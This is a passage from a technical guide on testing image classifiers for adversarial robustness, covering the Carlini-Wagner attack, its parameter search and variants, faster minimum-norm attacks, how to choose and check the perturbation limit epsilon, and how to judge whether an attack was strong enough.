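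Any gradient method can then minimise the objective over w. Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three found equally good images, but Adam was much faster. To avoid poor local minima, they also suggest starting from several random points in a ball around the seed, with the ball's radius set to the smallest distance found so far.

### The search for c

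If c is too small, staying near the seed and incurring the penalty minimises the objective, so the attack fails. If c is too large, the first steps follow whatever direction reduces f fastest, and the search may settle on an error further away than necessary. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger distances. Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest c that produces an error. The resulting distance was within 5% of the distance from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

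No single value suits all images. When Rony and colleagues recorded the best c for each MNIST image, the values ran from about 0.0005 to 32, and networks with adversarial training often needed higher ones. CW therefore looks for c separately for each seed and target:

1. Start with some value of c and run Adam for a fixed number of steps.
2. If the run produced an error, try a smaller c. If it did not, try a larger one.
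3. Repeat for a fixed number of searches, halving the interval between the largest failing and the smallest working value.
4. Return the closest error from all the searches.

### The three-pixel example with CW

The three-pixel network from the PGD example shows how c works. Its third pixel is called d here because c now has another meaning. The margin is 2a − b + d − 0.9, which is 0.4 for the seed (0.6, 0.4, 0.5). With two classes and κ = 0, f equals the margin when the network classifies the input correctly and is 0 otherwise.

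While f is positive, the objective is lowest when each pixel changes by c/2 times its coefficient in the margin, in the direction that lowers the margin. This perturbation, −(c/2) × (2, −1, 1), reduces the margin to 0.4 − 3c.

| c | Image | Margin | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (0.550, 0.425, 0.475) | 0.25 | 0.061 |
| 0.10 | (0.500, 0.450, 0.450) | 0.10 | 0.122 |
| 0.133 | (0.467, 0.467, 0.433) | 0 | 0.163 |
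| 0.50 | (0.467, 0.467, 0.433) | 0 | 0.163 |

A binary search between 0 and 1 would try 0.5 and 0.25, which work, then 0.125, which fails because it leaves a margin of 0.025. It would then try 0.1875, 0.156 and 0.141, and converge to 0.133. At 0.133 the two classes tie, and the slightest further change in the same direction produces an error. The smallest L2 change is 0.163.

PGD found an error in the same network by changing every pixel by just over 0.10. This perturbation has an L2 length of 0.173, compared with 0.163 for CW. Its largest pixel change is smaller, however, because CW changes pixel a by 0.133. A tester with an L-infinity limit of 0.12 would have to discard the CW image, even though the network fails within that limit. An L2 attack is therefore a poor way to check an L-infinity limit.

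With κ = 0.2, the attack succeeds only if the wrong class's logit leads by at least 0.2. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes this setting as the margin between logits "necessary to succeed". The search ends at c = 0.2 with the image (0.4, 0.5, 0.4), and the L2 distance grows from 0.163 to 0.245.

A CW suite made with κ = 0 consists largely of images on which the network's top two classes nearly tie. In *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, Li, Wang and Wu (2020) measured the length of the gradient of the loss for such images, taking the network's own answer as the label. In a two-class network, this length is proportional to one minus the probability of that answer, a factor of 0.001 for an image classified with 99.9% confidence and 0.5 at a tie. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the gradients were clearly longer for images from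 L2 attacks than for unaltered images. Images from L-infinity attacks, which usually lie further from the decision boundary, showed no such separation. A tester who wants confident errors from CW has to raise κ and accept larger changes to the images.

### Why CW compares logits

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f on 1,000 MNIST attacks before choosing the difference of logits. The table gives their results with the tanh variable. The averages cover successful attacks only.

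| Penalty f | Distance, random target | Success | Distance, hardest target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 | 100% |
| Difference of probabilities | 3.22 | 44% | 2.93 | 18% |
| Difference of probabilities, smoothed | 3.47 | 44% | 3.09 | 17% |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability | 4.03 | 55% | 3.55 | 24% |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 | 100% |
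| Difference of logits | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 | 100% |
| Difference of logits, smoothed | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 | 100% |

The difference of probabilities seems to give the smallest changes, but only because it failed on the harder attacks, which then dropped out of the average. Among the penalties that always worked, the difference of logits gave the smallest distances and cross-entropy the largest. (The logarithmic penalty is hard to interpret, since the printed formula takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.)

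A single value of c has to balance distance against error for a whole run, which is possible only if the gradient of f stays roughly the same size. The gradient of cross-entropy varies too much. Carlini and Wagner measured an average of 2⁻²⁰ near the seed and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, which is about half a million times larger. A c large enough to get the search moving is therefore far too large near the boundary. Logits change almost linearly between a seed and its adversarial example, so when f is based on logits, the same c can work throughout the run.

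### The L-infinity and L0 versions

Carlini and Wagner found that replacing the squared L2 distance with the largest pixel change works very badly as an L-infinity attack. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The distance term penalises only the first, so the next step might reduce it to 0.48 while f pushes the second up to 0.51. The penalty then falls only on the second, so the first can grow again, and the search swings back and forth without reducing both.

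Their remedy is to penalise every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold τ (tau):

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1. After each run, if every change is below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from its current solution. Otherwise it stops. The printed formula omits the absolute value, which is needed to penalise large reductions in brightness. This version finds c by starting from a very low value and doubling it until the attack works.

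In the three-pixel example, causing an error requires changing every pixel by just over 0.10. After 21 reductions, τ is 0.109, and the attack can still find an error with all three changes below τ. The next reduction lowers τ to 0.098, where the attack cannot find an error and stops. This locates the smallest L-infinity change to within about 10%.

The L0 version minimises the number of changed pixels. It runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the error, permanently restores that pixel to its original value, and repeats until the L2 attack fails. In the example, it would restore b and d and change only a, lowering it from 0.6 to just under 0.4.

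### The distances reported in 2017

At a security conference in 2017, Carlini and Wagner presented results comparing their attacks with the best then available. These included DeepFool, an L2 attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary, and the iterated sign attack of Kurakin and colleagues. Each cell below gives the average distances for the easiest wrong class, a random one and the hardest one, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For ImageNet, the second and third figures come from 100 randomly chosen classes per image.

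| Attack and distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW, L2 | 1.36 / 1.76 / 2.60 | 0.17 / 0.33 / 0.51 | 0.32 / 0.96 / 2.22 |
| DeepFool, L2 (easiest class only) | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| CW, L-infinity | 0.13 / 0.16 / 0.23 | 0.0092 / 0.013 / 0.019 | 0.004 / 0.006 / 0.01 |
| Iterated sign attack, L-infinity | 0.14 / 0.19 / 0.26 | 0.0078 / 0.014 / 0.023 | 0.004 / 0.01 / 0.03 |
| CW, L0 (pixels changed) | 8.5 / 16 / 33 | 5.9 / 13 / 24 | 48 / 410 / 5,200 |

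CW found an error for every image and target. Its advantage was clear for L2 and slight for L-infinity. The paper reports that for the easiest class on CIFAR-10, the iterated sign attack needed a distance of 0.0078 and CW needed 0.0092, which contradicts its statement that CW found closer examples for every distance and dataset.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They describe small or undefended networks, one of which had only 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and each distance is just the smallest that one attack found. They still show that the size of the change needed depends heavily on the dataset. For the easiest class, the average L2 change was 1.36 on MNIST, eight times that on CIFAR-10.

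### Rounding to whole pixel values

CW treats brightness as continuous, but saving the image in 8 bits rounds every value by up to half a level, or 0.002. This rarely matters for a PGD image with an epsilon of 0.1, but a CW image may lie so close to the decision boundary that rounding moves it back across.

On the 0-to-255 scale, the three-pixel solution is (119, 119, 110.5). Rounding the last value down to 110 gives a margin of −0.002, so the network is wrong. Rounding it up to 111 gives a margin of +0.002, so the network is right again.

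Rounding can erase most of the perturbation in a large image. The ImageNet network in the 2017 experiments takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. An L2 distance of 0.32 spread evenly would change each value by about 0.16 of a level, and rounding would restore the seed exactly. Real perturbations are uneven, so part of them survives, but rounding may remove the part that caused the error.

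Carlini and Wagner round each value to the nearest level. If rounding removes the error, they change one pixel value at a time until the error returns. This always worked in their tests. They count only rounded images as successes. Other implementations may return unrounded numbers, so a tester should save the suite in its final format, reload it and rerun the network before counting failures.

### Cost

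To compare the seven penalties, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 searches for c with 10,000 Adam steps in each, a total of 200,000 steps for one seed and one target. Mądry and colleagues' PGD attack on MNIST takes 40 steps, one five-thousandth as many. The 10,000 steps were more than most runs needed, since Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time. The comparison also favours PGD somewhat, because a PGD run tests only one epsilon, while a CW distance can be compared with any epsilon.

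Rony and colleagues timed CW with 9 searches of up to 10,000 steps, stopping a search early when it no longer improved. They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset on one graphics card, and compared CW with their own attack, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), limited to 100 steps:

| Dataset | CW: gradients per image | CW: time for 1,000 images | CW: mean L2 | DDN: time for 1,000 images | DDN: mean L2 |
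|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54,007 | 14 minutes | 1.40 | 1.5 seconds | 1.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36,009 | 30 minutes | 0.154 | 4.7 seconds | 0.150 |
| ImageNet | 21,309 | 35 hours | 0.469 | 10 minutes | 0.383 |

The L-infinity version also takes a lot of computation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) tried 8 values of c with 30 values of τ on MNIST, and used only 100 test images for this reason.

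Many later studies shorten the search. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) uses 9 searches of 1,000 steps. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) uses 7 searches of 200 steps on MNIST and 9 of 100 on CIFAR-10. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) sets c to 100 and allows only one search step, so it effectively does no search.

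These shortcuts weaken the attack most when errors are hard to find. Rony and colleagues also ran CW on MNIST for 100 steps with one fixed c, after tuning c and the learning rate for that budget. The untargeted attack still succeeded on 99.4% of images. The attack targeting the hardest wrong class for each image succeeded on 31.7%, compared with 100% for the full attack.

### Faster minimum-norm attacks

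DDN avoids the search for c by dropping the penalty. The perturbation starts with length 1. At each step DDN moves it in the direction that raises the loss, then rescales it to the current length. The next length is 5% shorter if the image was already misclassified and 5% longer if not. On the three-pixel network the length would shrink from 1 to about 0.163 in roughly 40 steps and then hover around the boundary. DDN also rounds the image to 256 levels at every step, so its result needs no correction for rounding afterwards.

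On ordinary networks, DDN's distances were close to CW's or smaller. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, 1,000 steps of DDN gave a mean distance of 1.84, compared with 2.08 for the full CW attack, though DDN failed on 0.4% of the images. Taking the smallest distance from CW, DDN and DeepFool for each image lowered the mean to 1.69, so a tester relying on CW alone would have overstated the mean distance to the nearest error by almost a quarter.

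*AttackBench* compared attacks, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, or about 1,000 steps. Auto-PGD needs an epsilon, so the benchmark doubled or halved epsilon until it had one value at which the attack succeeded and one at which it failed, then searched between them. Under L2, DDN and Auto-PGD tied for first on CIFAR-10, and DDN came first on ImageNet. Under L-infinity, a targeted version of Auto-PGD came first on both datasets. CW's L-infinity version was among the five worst attacks on CIFAR-10, scoring 62.5% compared with 97.6% for the top attack.

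By 2026, at least one leading set of minimum-norm attacks no longer included CW. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) assembled seven such attacks, including DDN and a version of Auto-PGD that adjusts epsilon for each image as it runs. They allowed up to 500 steps per run and added runs from random starts and runs targeting particular wrong classes. An algorithm then allocated a fixed budget to the runs that reduced the distances most per pass. For L2, it selected three of the newer attacks and left out DDN.

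The largest budget was 12,000 passes per image, or about 6,000 steps, which is 3% of the 200,000 steps in Carlini and Wagner's comparison. On 13 networks not used to choose the runs, the combination equalled or beat AutoAttack on 12 under L2 and 10 under L-infinity, judged by distance over the whole range of epsilons. At AutoAttack's usual L-infinity epsilon, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 percentage points on average. Attacks built around a fixed epsilon therefore remain a strong choice for testing a single L-infinity limit. For measuring L2 distances, testers have better choices than CW, which is now mainly useful for reproducing or extending older results.

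### What "CW" means in papers and software

"CW" can also mean PGD with the CW loss, as it does in Mądry and colleagues' tables. That version tends to produce more confident errors than the original attack, whose errors are near-ties between classes, so two test suites labelled "CW" may be very different.

Values for c, κ and the number of searches usually indicate that a study ran the original attack, while an epsilon and a step size usually indicate PGD. Some descriptions are ambiguous. *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2021) lists c and κ for its L2 version of CW, but its L-infinity version has both a c of 5 and an epsilon of 4, 8 or 16, so it cannot be the original algorithm unchanged. Reported distances can also mislead because some are squared. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics* gives squared L2 distances for CW, so the three-pixel example's distance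 of 0.163 would become 0.027.

A software function named CW may not search for c. *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020) describes a version in which the user supplies one value of c, and the example call sets it to 1 with 100 steps. That value would work on the three-pixel network, where the attack needs a c of only 0.133. If all the network's logits were ten times smaller, its answers and nearest error would stay the same, but the attack would need a c of 1.33. With c fixed at 1, the attack would then report no error at any distance.

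As with Auto-PGD, the *AttackBench* scores for the L2 attack depend heavily on which library implements it. The table gives the scores for an undefended CIFAR-10 network and an adversarially trained one.

| Library | Score, undefended | Score, adversarially trained | Success, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0% | 94.4% | 99.9% |
| Foolbox | 95.8% | 94.4% | 100% |
| CleverHans | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
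| ART | 84.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| Torchattacks | 65.3% | 84.4% | 72.9% |

Good implementations of CW still perform respectably on these two networks, where the best attacks scored 98.9% and 98.4%. The low success rates in the last two rows should make a tester suspicious. For Torchattacks, the fixed c is a likely cause. The ART version made about three backward passes for every forward pass, so it used up its allowance after fewer steps.

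The attack can also give poor results if the network's outputs or inputs are in the wrong format. Carlini's (2016) original code expects a network without its softmax layer, because f compares logits. If the network returns probabilities, the penalty becomes a difference of probabilities, which succeeded on only 44% of random targets in the 2017 comparison. Torchattacks expects pixel values between 0 and 1, so any further rescaling has to happen inside the network.

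## Choosing the perturbation limit epsilon

Epsilon determines which errors count as failures. The three-pixel network, for example, passes at 0.09 and fails at 0.12.

Epsilon also determines whether the borrowed label is safe. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state the assumption formally. If O(x) is the label that people would give an image x, a test with limit ε assumes that

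O(x + δ) = O(x) for every δ of size at most ε

The smallest change that would make people assign a seed image x to a different class has size ε\*(x). If ε is larger than ε\*(x), the test permits some images whose correct class differs from that of x, and it counts the network as wrong for classifying them correctly. ε\* varies between seeds, but a test normally uses one ε for all of them, so a limit that suits most images can still be too large for some.

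### Units and scales

Mądry and colleagues use a limit of 0.3 for MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 8 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255. The CIFAR-10 limit is therefore smaller, at about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Pixels from 0 to 1 | Pixels from 0 to 255 | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 4 | Usual limit for ImageNet |
| 0.031 | 8 | Usual limit for CIFAR-10 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | Smallest PGD limit in Harel-Canada and colleagues' study |
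| 0.3 | 76.5 | Usual limit for MNIST |
| 0.5 | 127.5 | Any image can become uniform grey |

Setting epsilon to 8 in a program that uses pixel values from 0 to 1 removes the limit, because no pixel can change by more than 1. Setting it to 0.031 in a program that uses values from 0 to 255 allows a change of about a thirtieth of a level, which disappears when the program saves the image.

A subtler error is to apply epsilon to normalised inputs without rescaling it. Many programs subtract the average brightness of the training images from each pixel value and divide the result by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, an epsilon of 0.031 (8/255) applied after this step allows a change of only 0.0078 (2/255) in the original image. The correct limit would be 0.125. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka,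 2025) reports that one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 28% at 8/255 and 62% at 2/255, so this mistake would have greatly overstated its robustness. Colour channels often have different standard deviations, so each would need its own limit. It is simpler to make normalisation the first layer of the network and set epsilon on the original pixels.

Even rounding epsilon can matter. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks, flags seven CIFAR-10 entries for using 0.031 instead of 8/255. A limit of 0.031 equals about 7.9 levels, so each pixel value in an 8-bit image can change by at most 7 levels instead of 8.

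An attack's code can also exceed a correctly stated epsilon. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, examined an attack that had reduced the accuracy of Fort's own defence to almost zero. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Each round limited the change to 8/255, but measured it from the previous round's output instead of the seed. The largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and it could reach 160/255. Two of the attack's developers acknowledged the mistake. A tester can catch this error by subtracting each seed from its saved test image and checking the largest difference.

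### Customary limits

The usual L-infinity limits are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues, who used the first two, wanted the permitted region to capture perceptual similarity and left better measures of similarity to future research. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used the same limits for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in the paper that introduced the *RobustBench* leaderboard, along with an L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. They took these limits from the literature, on the understanding that the true label should stay the same within them. Shared limits make results comparable, but they are conventions, so a tester still has to check that they suit the images being tested.

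The MNIST limit can be almost ten times the CIFAR-10 limit because MNIST digits contrast strongly with their background. Even at a limit of 0.3, full ink and blank background differ in brightness by at least 0.4.

In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 leaderboard still used an epsilon of 8/255. Its top network had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, while the accuracy of a network with ordinary training fell from 94.78% on unaltered images to zero under attack.

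*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong. In its experiments, even simple detectors spotted almost all of the altered images, and detection seemed to get easier as resolution increased. Redgrave and Czajka found that people notice the changes too. They gave 330 people examples of perturbed and unperturbed images, then showed them a mix of both in photographs of birds. Participants recognised over 80% of the images perturbed by 8/255 as altered, and most of those perturbed by 4/255, but did poorly at 1/255.

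These results matter if an attacker has to go unnoticed. They matter less for testing whether a network can identify a bird in a visibly noisy photograph, since people can notice the noise and still recognise the bird.

Harel-Canada and colleagues used PGD limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which their settings table lists jointly for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their CW formula keeps pixels between 0 and 1. If the PGD limits use that scale for CIFAR-10, they equal 25.5, 51 and 76.5 pixel levels, or about three, six and ten times the customary limit of 8/255. If they apply to inputs normalised with a standard deviation of 0.25, they equal about 6, 13 and 19 levels, and two of the three still exceed the customary limit. The researchers count every successful attack as a detected defect, so their CIFAR-10 defects may include images that no longer show the original class. Anyone reusing these test suites should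 measure the pixel changes and have people check the labels before treating the reported defects as model errors.

### Accuracy at every epsilon

A tester can compare CW distances with any epsilon, so one distance per seed is enough to plot robust accuracy against epsilon. The share of seeds with a distance greater than epsilon estimates robust accuracy at that epsilon. A seed that the network already misclassifies has a distance of zero. If the attack finds no error for a seed, the tester should treat its distance as infinite and keep it in the total, because dropping it would lower the estimate of robust accuracy.

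Suppose CW returns these L2 distances for ten images:

0, 0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.46, 0.57, 0.74, 1.10

| ε | Distances above ε | Estimated robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 6 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 30% |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0% |

The curve is a staircase. It starts at 90%, drops ten points at 0.08 and another ten at 0.15, and continues in ten-point drops until it reaches zero at 1.10. It falls quickly at first and then flattens because the last three distances are far apart.

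The area under this curve equals the mean distance, 0.40, but different curves can have the same area. A network with five distances of 0.05 and five of 0.75 would also have a mean of 0.40, but its robust accuracy at 0.5 would be 50% instead of 30%. The mean distance alone is therefore not enough to determine which network is better at the limit that matters.

Like any attack result, this curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the attack overestimated every distance in the example by 20%, the distance of 0.57 would really be 0.475, and accuracy at an epsilon of 0.5 would be 20%.

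PGD can produce a similar curve. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) does this with a binary search on epsilon, using 20 steps of size 0.15ε at each value for attacks with full access to the network. A binary search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one limit also succeeds at every larger one. This is true of a perfect attack, since the larger region contains the smaller one, but PGD may miss an error at 8/255 after finding one at 4/255. A tester who runs PGD at several fixed limits should therefore count an input that fails at one limit as failing at all larger ones.

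Comparing networks at a single epsilon can give a misleading ranking. Redgrave and Czajka trained a wide CIFAR-10 network in several ways and tested it with AutoAttack. Their own method, SIP-AT, leaves the most informative parts of each training image unperturbed. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 37.5 | 5.6 | 0.03 | 0.0 |
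| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.9 | 80.1 | 76.0 | 66.3 | 45.5 |
| SIP-AT | 86.1 | 81.3 | 75.7 | 63.0 | 36.5 |

SIP-AT is ahead at an epsilon of 1/255 but nine points behind at 8/255. The ordinary network still classifies over a third of the images correctly at 1/255, but appears to have no robustness at 8/255.

Curves can also show when robustness depends on the limit used in training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained at 0.3, performed at least as well at smaller limits, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3, which a test at 0.3 alone would not have shown.

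### Limits in different distances

A limit in one distance has no equivalent in another. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of

√3072 × 8/255 = 1.74

This is more than three times the customary L2 limit of 0.5, but the two limits define regions of different shapes. The L2 limit allows a single value to change by 0.5, which is sixteen times the L-infinity limit.

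*Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) uses CIFAR perturbation limits for three distance measures, including L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all values. The table shows what each limit allows.

| Limit | If every value changes equally | Largest change to one value | Greatest L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 = 12 | 1.0/255 each | 1 | 3.46 |
| L2 = 0.5 | 2.3/255 each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L-infinity = 0.03 | 7.7/255 each | 0.03 | 1.66 |

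The L1 limit allows up to twelve values to go from black to full brightness, which gives an L2 length of √12, or about 3.46. If the same total change is spread over the whole image, each value changes by barely one brightness level.

If the nearest error to a CIFAR-10 image is 0.5 away in L2 distance, the nearest in L-infinity distance could be anywhere between 2.3/255 and 127.5/255 away. If no error exists within an L2 distance of 1.74, none exists within an L-infinity limit of 8/255, because the L-infinity region lies inside the L2 one. CW cannot establish that no error exists within 1.74, because it gives only the distance to the closest error it found, and there may be a closer one.

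The L2 length that an L-infinity limit allows also grows with image resolution. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture, a limit of 4/255 allows an L2 length of 6.1. This is 3.5 times the length allowed on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, although each value may change only half as much.

Mądry and colleagues ran L2 attacks on the MNIST network they had trained with an L-infinity limit. They reported quite good accuracy even at an L2 limit of 4.5, where they thought the changes were large enough to confuse a person. For each image, Rony and colleagues later took the smallest L2 distance at which any of three attacks caused an error. These distances averaged 1.69, so at most 38% of images could have had a distance of 4.5 or more, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier report of quite good accuracy at that limit.

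Some researchers choose limits to distinguish between networks rather than to preserve labels. For L1 attacks, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses limits of 2 and 4 for ordinary CIFAR networks, 4 and 12 for two adversarially trained ones, and 20 and 255 for an adversarially trained ImageNet network. The limits for the adversarially trained networks were chosen so that the attack would neither fail nor succeed on almost every image. Such limits are useful for studying attacks, but success rates at different limits are unsuitable for ranking networks, and the paper does not pool them.

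None of these distances matches human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in which an L2 change of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise with the same L2 norm leaves the bird clearly recognisable. They also prove that finding a distance that is always consistent with people's labels is as hard as solving the classification task, because a program with such a distance could label any image correctly by copying the label of its nearest example.

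### Labels that change within epsilon

At an L-infinity epsilon of 0.5, every pixel can reach a brightness of 0.5, so every image can become the same uniform grey. A network gives this grey image only one answer, so its true robust accuracy cannot exceed 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. Mądry and colleagues point to a defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at an epsilon of 0.7. That accuracy was measured only with FGSM, and such a high result shows that the attack was weak.

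The labels people give images can change well before that point. Tramèr and colleagues matched each of 100 MNIST test digits with the closest training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then altered each digit to resemble that image as closely as epsilon permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled samples of these images mixed with unaltered digits. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw the image chose the same new digit.

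| L-infinity limit | Labels changed, automated method | Labels changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues searched for changes that would alter a person's answer, while PGD searches for changes that alter the network's, so these percentages do not estimate how many images in a PGD suite have the wrong label. Their experiment still shows that the label assumption fails for some digits at the usual limit of 0.3, and for most of the hand-altered ones at 0.4.

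A network can reach high robust accuracy by ignoring changes that turn one digit into another. One MNIST network was mathematically proven to classify 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the hand-altered digits at that limit, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that had become different digits. Among the digits whose labels had changed at 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% and a network trained against PGD on none. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but the ordinary network also did better than the PGD-trained one at 0.4. If epsilon is too large, choosing the network with the highest robust accuracy can therefore favour one that misses meaningful changes.

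Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier experiments on photographs in which an L-infinity change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Both values are larger than the usual limits.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested human accuracy at an epsilon of 8/255. They ran AutoAttack on their best CIFAR-10 network, which topped the leaderboard, and collected the 2,629 images out of 10,000 that it misclassified. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of these images and then the originals. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, the team estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%.

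That estimate implies that the raters classified about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. They did about 25% better on the originals, so they also misread more than a tenth of those. Some of their errors on the attacked images therefore come from images that were hard to read before the attack. Three raters from the same team are also too few for a precise figure.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two of four raters (three people and the language model GPT-4) labelled it correctly. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people and the network chose the same wrong class. Most of the others were too ambiguous to identify.

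Removing the invalid images raised the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The higher figure may be an overestimate, since a different perturbation of the same seed might have fooled the network while leaving the label clear.

The proportion of invalid images also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite research showing that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. A limit that preserves labels in attacks on an ordinary network may therefore be too large for a robust one.

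Fort found similar effects on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience two images, each changed by at most 8/255, and a short list of possible classes. Most of the audience mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the network had. Two selected images cannot establish how often this happens, but they support Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that the customary limit does not guarantee that the original label still applies.

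### Setting and checking a limit

1. **Start from the expected changes.** For a security test, epsilon should reflect what an attacker could alter, including whether the change has to escape notice. For a camera, the tester can photograph a still scene repeatedly and measure how much the pixels vary. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 levels, the largest change among 3,072 values will typically be 5 or 6 levels, which suggests an L-infinity limit of about 6/255. The typical L2 length would be about 0.33. An attack within either limit is still harsher than the noise, because it chooses the most damaging pattern.

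2. **Fix the distance and scale.** The tester should write the limit in a form such as "L-infinity 6/255 on original pixels" and measure the final images against their seeds.

3. **Check the labels with people.** Raters from outside the team should see attacked images at the proposed limit, mixed with unaltered seeds, and should be able to answer that no class fits. The sample should include attacks on the most robust network in the comparison. If 100 randomly chosen attacked images all keep their labels, the true share of changed labels could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If many labels change, the tester should lower epsilon and repeat the check.

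4. **Report several limits.** A CIFAR-10 test might use 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, along with the limit used in training and one slightly above it. The report should give robust accuracy at each limit next to the share of checked images that kept their labels. If a network fails on 200 of 1,000 seeds at 8/255 and people find that 15% of those failing images have lost their label, about 170 failures remain.

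## Checking that the attack was strong enough

If an attack finds an error within epsilon and the image's true label is unchanged, the network has failed the test, however crude the attack was. An attack that finds no error may have missed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this as an asymmetry, because an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore only an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy.

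Formal verification gives a lower bound. A verifier calculates how far the logits could move if every pixel varied by up to epsilon, and certifies an image if the correct class would still lead in the worst case. For the three-pixel network at an epsilon of 0.09, this guarantees a margin of at least 0.04. In a deep network, the calculated ranges tend to widen with each layer, so a verifier may fail to certify an image that is safe.

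One MNIST network's developers reported a robust accuracy of 96.38% under attack at an epsilon of 0.3 and proved that the true figure was at least 93.32%, which left 306 of the 10,000 test images undecided. Croce and Hein then ran stronger attacks and lowered the upper bound from 96.38% to 93.96%, leaving 64 undecided. Verification programs can also be faulty, and Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established ones.

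### One network, several scores

Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained MNIST network with increasing effort at an epsilon of 0.3:

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

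All the runs attacked the same network, so the 3.9-point gap in accuracy between the weakest and strongest PGD runs comes entirely from the attack. Adding restarts to the 40-step attack lowered accuracy by 2.8 points and adding steps lowered it by 1.4, but the restarts took eight times as much computation as the longer run. Accuracy was still falling at the largest budget, so a larger one would probably have lowered it below 89.3%.

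On CIFAR-10, at an epsilon of 8/255, the network's accuracy was 50.0% against a 7-step attack and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. A pixel could not cross the whole permitted range in 7 steps but could in 20, and the extra steps also gave the search more time.

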